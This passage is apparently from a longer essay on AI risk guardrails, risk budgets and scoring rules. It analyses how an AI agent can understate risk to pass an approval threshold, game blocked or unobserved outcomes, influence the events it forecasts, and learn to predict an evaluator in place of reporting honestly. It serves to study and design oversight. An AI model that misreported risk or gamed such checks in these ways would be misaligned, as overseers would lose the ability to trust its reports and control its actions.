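No one has yet built and tested the proposed system. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the predictor estimates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harm from the hospital update because its data included few similar faults, the theorem gives no protection, although the damage would be the same as from a deliberate underestimate.

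### When permitted risks add up

A guardrail that checks each action separately can permit a large total risk. In the bandit game, even the guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. If every action had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%. If the hospital allows updates that each have an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is about 1% after 100 updates and 63% after 10,000.

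*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that even small risks of ruin are unacceptable. If taking such a risk once is reasonable, taking it again seems equally reasonable, and the probability of ruin approaches one as the number of risks grows. The paper therefore recommends treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable. That conclusion is too strong if people stop taking the risk or reduce it. For example, if the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time, the total probability of ruin never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

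The argument is also weaker for harms that people can recover from. If the benefit of each hospital update exceeds its expected loss, the total benefit of 10,000 updates exceeds their total expected loss, even though some harm is likely. Ruin is different because it also destroys the benefits of all later actions, which an estimate of L for a single action can easily leave out.

Increases in log-odds can accumulate even faster. Suppose each answer raises the background risk for the next one. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000,000 and each answer adds 0.9 to the log-odds, every answer stays below an α of 1, but after 15 answers the risk is about 42%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases can combine in this way. Their limit for the whole period, A_safe, is meant to cover this, but whoever uses the system has to check or assume that the individual decisions stay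 within it. They suggest dividing a risk budget among releases but leave the details to future work.

Other proposals work out such budgets for agents:

- *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the estimated risk of each step with what remains of the budget. If the step would exceed it, the system tries alternatives, for example three times, and then gives a safe fallback response and stops.
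- *Insuring Every Action* (2026) prices each action against a fixed safe default, as an insurer would, and charges the price to a limited reserve. An action that the reserve cannot cover does not go ahead as proposed, and the system may replace it with a weaker one or refer it to someone else.
- *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) shares one budget among many agents, so it can refuse an action that would be allowed by itself because the total would be too high.

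*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates a limit using complete tasks, because a high total risk can come from one severe step or several moderate ones. For example, five independent steps with a 20% risk each give a total risk of 67%. The guarantee allows steps within a task to depend on one another, but it holds only if future tasks resemble the past ones used for calibration.

Retries can weaken a budget. Suppose an agent proposes four dangerous actions, and the estimator wrongly approves 5% of such actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of the four is about 19%.

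A budget also depends on accurate estimates. If the hospital limits total risk to 1% for the year and the system accurately reports a risk of 1 in 10,000 per update, the budget allows about 100 updates. If the system instead reports 1 in 1,000,000 for the same updates, the budget allows 10,000, with a 63% chance of at least one harm. If the system reports zero, the budget doesn't limit the number of updates at all.

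## When a proper scoring rule fails to elicit an honest risk estimate

Guardrails and risk budgets depend on honest reports. A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy only if the score is its sole reward, someone observes the outcome, and the report does not change that outcome. A system whose estimates determine which actions go ahead can easily violate all three conditions.

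### A bonus for approval

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action and reports the action's risk of harm, and a guardrail allows the action if the reported risk is below 5%. Developers train the agent with the Brier score, but they also give it a bonus of 0.01 each time an action goes ahead. They may do this unintentionally, for example by rewarding the agent for completing tasks, which it can't do when its actions are blocked.

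An agent whose credence p is above 5% can report p and forgo the bonus. If it reports just under 5% instead, its expected penalty rises by (p − 0.05)², the usual cost of a misreport under the Brier score, and it gains 0.01. The lower report is therefore better when

(p − 0.05)² < 0.01

which is true for every p between 5% and 15%. An agent with a credence of 14%, for example, takes on an extra penalty of 0.0081 to get a bonus of 0.01. A guardrail with a nominal limit of 5% therefore lets through actions with up to three times that risk.

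The distortion is larger for rare harms. With the same bonus and the hospital's threshold of 1 in 1,000, an agent gains by understating any risk up to about 10%, a hundred times the threshold. The logarithmic score penalises this kind of understatement more heavily, but a bonus of 0.01 would still make it worth understating risks up to about 0.8%.

### Setting the bar below the limit

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an overseer who knows about this incentive and designs the approval rule to account for it. They assume that the overseer announces the rule in advance, and that the agent knows its own risk and chooses the report with the highest total payoff. Their formulas use the probability of success, which is one minus the risk of harm used here.

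Whenever an overseer can sort agents perfectly, the best approval rule is provably not a straight-line function of the report. Under the Brier score, a straight-line rule would shift nearly every report by the same amount, which the overseer could subtract. But it would change the chance of approval gradually across the whole scale, so it could not separate a risk of 4.9% from one of 5.1%. A rule that does separate them gives some agents a reason to misreport, and no single correction recovers their credences.

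The misreporting is predictable, however, so the overseer can allow for it by setting the approval threshold below the real limit. Suppose the limit is still 5% but the bonus is only 0.0009. An agent with a credence of exactly 5% would incur an extra expected penalty of 0.03² = 0.0009 by reporting 2%, which cancels the bonus. If the guardrail approves only reports of 2% or less, an agent gains by reporting a risk low enough for approval if its credence is below 5%, and loses if its credence is above 5%.

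| Credence | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | approve |
| 3% | 2% | approve |
| 4.9% | 2% | approve |
| 5.1% | 5.1% | block |
| 10% | 10% | block |

All the decisions are correct, although some of the reports are not. The bar depends only on the limit, the scoring rule and the size of the bonus, so it works whatever share of the proposals is dangerous. But a report of 2% can now mean any credence from 2% to 5%. This is harmless if only the guardrail uses the report, but Lovén and Tarkoma warn that it is harmful if a clinician acts on the number, an analyst averages it with other forecasts, or an insurer uses it to set a premium.

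The chance of approval can rise gradually from 0 to 100% as the reported risk falls, provided it rises steeply enough. In the example, the guardrail could approve 11% of reports of 4%, 44% of reports of 3% and all reports of 2% or less, and agents below the limit would still do best to report 2%, or their true credence if that is lower. If the chance of approval rises slightly too slowly, some agents just below the limit will stop short of the report that guarantees approval, but the loss is small because it grows with the cube of the shortfall.

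### When the bonus is too large

With the original bonus of 0.01, the same calculation puts the bar 10 percentage points below the limit, at −5%. Reports cannot go below zero, so no simple bar sorts the agents correctly. Under the Brier score, such a bar exists only if the bonus is at most the square of the limit. The table gives the largest bonus that allows one for each of three limits. The logarithmic column assumes that agents cannot report less than one in a million.

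| Limit on risk | Brier score | Logarithmic score with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000014 |

The Brier score is a poor basis for approving actions with rare, severe harms, because even a tiny reward for approval outweighs the penalty for lying about the risk.

Without a floor, the logarithmic score always has a bar that works, because the penalty for understating a risk has no maximum. But the bar may be too low to use. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a bonus of 0.01, the bar is about 1 in 60 million. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 and the same bonus, it is about 10^−440, which is too small to store as a standard 64-bit floating-point number.

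An overseer who cannot reduce the bonus can randomize approvals. In the original example, the guardrail would approve a random quarter of the actions with a reported risk of zero and block everything else. The expected bonus would then be 0.0025, or 0.05², so only agents with credences below 5% would gain by reporting zero. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule among those that reject almost every agent above the limit, but it still blocks three quarters of the safe actions.

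Developers who control the reward can more simply subtract the value of approval whenever the guardrail approves an action. The agent then has no reason to seek approval and does best to report its credence. Both this remedy and setting the bar require knowing how much approval is worth to the agent. If the overseer sets the bar at 2% because they think approval is worth 0.0009, but approval is really worth 0.0016, agents with credences up to 6% will pass.

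### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

The agent may also be able to change which action it proposes. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider three properties of an agent under this kind of oversight. The agent is helpful if it always chooses the most valuable action, calibrated if its reported confidence always equals its chance of success, and autonomous if the overseer always approves. They prove that no agent can have all three properties if the most valuable action is sometimes too risky for the overseer to approve.

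Suppose the most useful hospital update has a 7% risk and the limit is 5%. The agent can report 7%, in which case the guardrail will block the update, or it can report less than 5% and go ahead. It can also propose a safer but less useful update, if one exists. The impossibility follows almost immediately from the definitions, because an honest report of a risk above the limit cannot pass. The incentive to underreport the risk is the more substantial result.

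The trilemma requires each report to match the risk of that particular action, because an agent can be calibrated in the ordinary sense while understating the risk of some actions. If half of its updates have a 1% risk and half have a 7% risk, it can report the average, 4%, for all of them and remain calibrated, so even those with a 7% risk would meet the 5% limit.

Lovén and colleagues derive the same adjusted bar for the Brier score and note that it also requires approval to be worth the same amount for every action. With a bar of 2%, an approval bonus of 0.0009 raises the effective limit to 5%, and a bonus of 0.0025 raises it to 7%. If approval is worth more for some actions than for others, a single bar may not sort them all correctly.

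Two proposals for keeping reports honest both give up some of the agent's autonomy. In the first, the agent hands risky tasks to a trusted person or a more capable system, and a verifier blocks any departure from this policy. In the second, a separate system estimates the risk and earns nothing for approval. This removes the incentive to understate risk, but the estimator has to know as much about the action as the agent does. The estimator can also score well despite serious mistakes. If its errors have a typical size σ, the share of actions it wrongly allows is proportional to σ, while its calibration loss is proportional to σ². Halving the errors would therefore cut the calibration loss to a quarter but only halve the share of wrongly allowed actions.

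### A test on small language models

Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on Qwen-2.5-7B with 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. They sampled up to 32 answers per task and used the average probability of the words in each answer as its confidence. They then added a bonus for confidence above a threshold to each answer's Brier score and selected the answer with the best total.

Selecting from 32 answers with no bonus halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking a single answer. When the bonus had four times the weight of the Brier score, the penalty was 41% higher than with no bonus. When the threshold was 70%, the model's confidence was between 70% and 80% in 66% of the selected answers to tasks it usually failed, compared with 19% when the researchers took a single answer. All five effects they tested for also appeared in two other small models.

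This is good evidence that optimising the combined reward favours overconfident answers, but only weak evidence about what models learn, because the researchers did not train the models. They made the selection themselves, using a formula that included the bonus.

With a sharp approval limit of 5%, an agent might not learn the dishonest strategy in training. If its credence is 14%, reporting 13% worsens its expected Brier score and still fails to win approval. Training in small steps could therefore leave the agent honest unless it happened to try a report below 5%. A gradual approval rule is easier to operate, but it may also be easier for an agent to learn to exploit, because each small understatement can increase the chance of approval and so be reinforced in training.

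### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecaster can also improve its score by influencing the event it predicts. In an extreme case, called confidence reward hacking, a model deliberately gives a wrong answer so that it can be sure of being wrong. More often, a forecast influences the event because people read it and respond.

Let f(q) be the probability of harm after people have seen a report of q. A report is a fixed point if q = f(q), which means that it is still accurate once people have reacted. The expected Brier penalty is

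(q − f(q))² + f(q) × (1 − f(q))

When reports have no influence, f is constant and only the first term matters. When they do, the forecaster can reduce the second term by making the event more certain, even if this makes the report less accurate.

Suppose a system publishes an estimate q of the risk that attackers will break into a hospital's servers this month, and a high estimate encourages attackers, so that the actual risk is f(q) = 0.1 + 0.5q. The fixed point, where the estimate equals the risk, is 20%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. Reporting zero has the lowest expected penalty, 0.10, although the risk is then 10%. If a high estimate instead makes staff more careful, so that f(q) = 0.3 − 0.5q, the fixed point is again 20%, but the expected penalty is lowest for a report of 27.5%, and the risk is then about 16%.

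In both cases the dishonest report reduces the risk of harm, but the forecaster's incentive is to make the outcome predictable, whether or not that makes it safe. Suppose a situation has two fixed points, at 1% and 99.9%. Either report would be accurate if made, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.0099 at the first and 0.001 at the second. A forecaster that chose the report with the lower penalty would make the harm almost certain.

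Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes/no questions where this influence is limited, they show that some scoring rules bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point, which is a report that matches the forecaster's belief after making it. This is not possible in general with three or more outcomes.

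Savage's curve φ, which generates every proper rule for a yes/no event, helps to explain the positive result. Setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) × φ′(q) / φ″(q)

where f′ is the influence of a small change in the report, φ′ is the slope of the curve and φ″ is how sharply it bends. The left-hand side is the error in the report. If φ(q) = e^(−Kq), the ratio φ′/φ″ is −1/K, so a large K makes the error small. In the example with the attackers, K = 100 gives a best report of 19% when the risk is 19.5%.

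However, such a rule puts almost all its weight on very low thresholds. With K = 100, a decision with a 20% threshold gets about two billionths of the weight of one with a threshold near zero. The report with the best expected score is nearly honest, but the penalty for a careless estimate around 20% is negligible.

Bengio and colleagues propose removing the feedback instead. Under their proposal, training never uses the effects of the predictor's deployed answers, and developers may not use those effects to choose which predictor to train or deploy next. The predictor can still forecast how people will react to an answer, but it gets no reward for causing a reaction that makes the answer correct.

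This removes the system's incentive to influence events, but its reports can still influence them. It also limits how a hospital can learn from experience, because the feedback returns if staff retrain the system on updates that its own reports affected, or keep whichever version scored best in use. A less restrictive option is to hide a random sample of reports from everyone who might act on them and score only those. The system would then do best by stating what the risk would be if nobody read the report, which may differ from the risk after a published warning.

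### Outcomes that nobody observes

Blocking an action prevents anyone from finding out whether it would have caused harm. Suppose the hospital blocks updates with a reported risk above 1 in 1,000, gives no penalty for them, and uses the Brier score for the rest. A system with a credence of 1 in 10,000 that an update will cause harm expects a penalty of about 0.0001 if it reports honestly. It expects none if it reports a risk above 1 in 1,000, so its best strategy is to do that for every update.

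Recording blocked updates as harmless does not solve the problem. A report just above 1 in 1,000 then has a penalty of only about 0.000001, which is lower than the expected penalty for honestly reporting 1 in 10,000. The false records are also misleading as training data. In the earlier example, forecaster B's reports led the hospital to block 9,000 database updates, 90 of which would have caused harm. A new system trained on records that show all 9,000 as harmless would learn that such updates are safe.

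One solution is to allow a few risky actions at random. According to Lovén and colleagues, a 2014 paper by Chen and others shows that forecasters whose reports guide a decision stay honest if every option has some chance of being chosen and the scores are adjusted for that chance. If the hospital allowed a random 1% of the updates it would normally block, it would multiply their penalties by 100, so that the average penalty was the same as if it had allowed and scored them all.

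For the 9,000 database updates, this means allowing about 90, which would cause an expected 0.9 harms. With a loss of 999 for each harm, the experiment adds about 810 units to the hospital's total loss of 18,900. The experiment may be worth that added loss, although there is a 40% chance that none of the 90 updates causes harm. For harms a thousand times as severe, the expected loss would be about 900,000, so the hospital should use a test copy of its servers instead.

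A proper scoring rule fails to reward an honest estimate of extinction risk because nobody is left to score the forecast if extinction happens. A forecaster who believes the risk is p and reports q expects a Brier penalty of (1 − p) × q², which is lowest when q is zero, whatever the value of p. The expected logarithmic penalty is also lowest when q is zero, because nobody can impose the infinite penalty for reporting zero if extinction happens.

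### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes a method for questions that cannot be resolved. Each forecaster is scored on how well they predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who are scored on predicting the first group's median. The scores don't depend on the event, so they are available immediately. If forecasters expect the other group to work out the most accurate answer, their best strategy is to do the same.

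The method rewards agreement, so its estimates are only as reliable as the forecasters' reasons for agreeing. If everyone expects everyone else to report 1%, they can all get perfect scores by reporting 1%, whatever the evidence implies. The method also discourages forecasters from using information that others lack. Suppose an engineer has found a hidden fault and puts the risk of harm at 1 in 100, but expects the other group's median to be 1 in 10,000. The engineer gets a better score by reporting 1 in 10,000.

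Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, which may be a serious weakness for AI systems. Two copies of the same model will often agree because they had the same training, so they could score very well while sharing the same mistake. If agreement is measured by squared distance, the score also barely distinguishes a report of zero from a report of 1 in 10,000.

Another approach is to ask about events that will happen sooner or more often than the harm. For example, the hospital could score predictions of near misses, such as updates that damage records but leave an intact backup. But this only tests forecasts of how often near misses happen, not how often they lead to serious harm. Suppose near misses happen in 1% of updates and serious harm can occur only after one. If 1% of near misses lead to serious harm, the risk of serious harm per update is 1 in 10,000. If 10% do, it is 1 in 1,000. The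 forecasters' scores on near misses would be the same in both cases. Similarly, someone who accurately predicts AI incidents over the next year may still be wrong about how likely those incidents are to lead to a catastrophe.

### Prizes for first place

In a contest that rewards only the winner, a forecaster does best by maximising the chance of finishing first, which is not the same as minimising the expected penalty. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that such competition leads forecasters to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

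Suppose ten systems compete for a prize for the best Brier score by assessing 10,000 hospital updates, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing harm. If they all report 1 in 10,000, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning. If one of them reports zero instead, its chance rises to 37%, the probability that no update causes harm. Overstating the risk would also help, because a system that reports 2 in 10,000 wins if at least two updates cause harm, which has a probability of 26%.

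The logarithmic score does not prevent this. The system that reports zero receives an infinite penalty if an update causes harm, but only first place counts in this contest, so an infinite penalty is no worse than any other losing score.

The same thing can happen even when no system is trying to win. If developers test ten models on 10,000 cases and keep the one with the best score, a model that always reports zero has a 37% chance of being selected over nine perfectly accurate ones. A longer test makes this much less likely. With a million updates and about 100 expected harms, reporting zero earns a better Brier score than reporting the true probability only if fewer than 50 harms occur, and the chance of that is well under one in a million.

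Witkowski and colleagues, in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2023), restore honesty by replacing the ranking with a lottery. If the penalties are between 0 and 1 and there are n contestants, each contestant wins with probability

(1 + average penalty of the others − own penalty) / n

These probabilities are never negative and add up to one. Each contestant's chance of winning falls linearly as their own penalty rises, so they maximise that chance by minimising their expected penalty. Under a proper rule, they do this by reporting their credence.

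The lottery gives almost no reward for accuracy about rare events. With ten contestants and the Brier score, someone who reports zero instead of the true 1 in 10,000 reduces their chance of winning by one in a billion. To reward skill more strongly, the researchers also propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is then optimal if contestants regard the questions as independent, but they should not regard a thousand updates that share the same software as independent.

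### What a good score reveals about beliefs

Training changes a system's outputs according to their rewards, so a system can score well without reporting what it internally represents as likely. A deployed system usually receives no score, so its reports depend on how its training generalises, which proofs about the best report under a scoring rule do not cover.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train a system to report honestly on facts that its developers cannot observe. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the system considers it the most likely answer. An honest answer can still be wrong, as when a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes.

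Friedl and colleagues first show that if a reliable check rewards every true answer, the best strategy is to give the answer one believes most likely. For example, a referee who is rewarded whenever an infallible video review confirms a decision should follow the assistant referees, even though they are occasionally wrong. Developers can therefore give a system a reason to be honest without being able to read its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones.

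The impossibility result concerns cases outside training. An evaluator may judge every training answer correctly but make mistakes in other situations. A system that answers honestly then gets the same reward throughout training as one that predicts what the evaluator would say. If the training method doesn't favor either system, it may produce the one that predicts the evaluator. The problem is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, because every system that performs optimally in all situations will reproduce those mistakes.

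The theorem shows that rewarding behaviour cannot rule out a dishonest system, not that training will usually produce one. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues. The theorem does not exclude methods that favour honest systems for some other reason, such as feedback based on a model's internal workings. The real problem may be harder, because the theorem assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables.

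Friedl and colleagues study direct assertions rather than probabilities. An honest assertion reveals very little about the risk of a rare harm, because "this update is harmless" is the answer most likely to be true whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3. A hospital needs the probability, but the same ambiguity can arise with probabilities. A system that estimates the probability of harm and one that estimates the probability of recorded harm can get the same score under every proper scoring rule until the records are wrong. The same is true of the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" in the discussion of guardrails.

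Suppose a new type of update then corrupts records in 1 in 100 cases without the hospital's monitoring software detecting it. The first system might report a risk of 1%, while the second would report almost zero and get the better score, because the scoring relies on the software's records. Staff could look for this problem by giving a test copy of the servers faults that the software misses, then scoring the reports against the changes they made. A good result would apply only to the kinds of fault they had thought to introduce.
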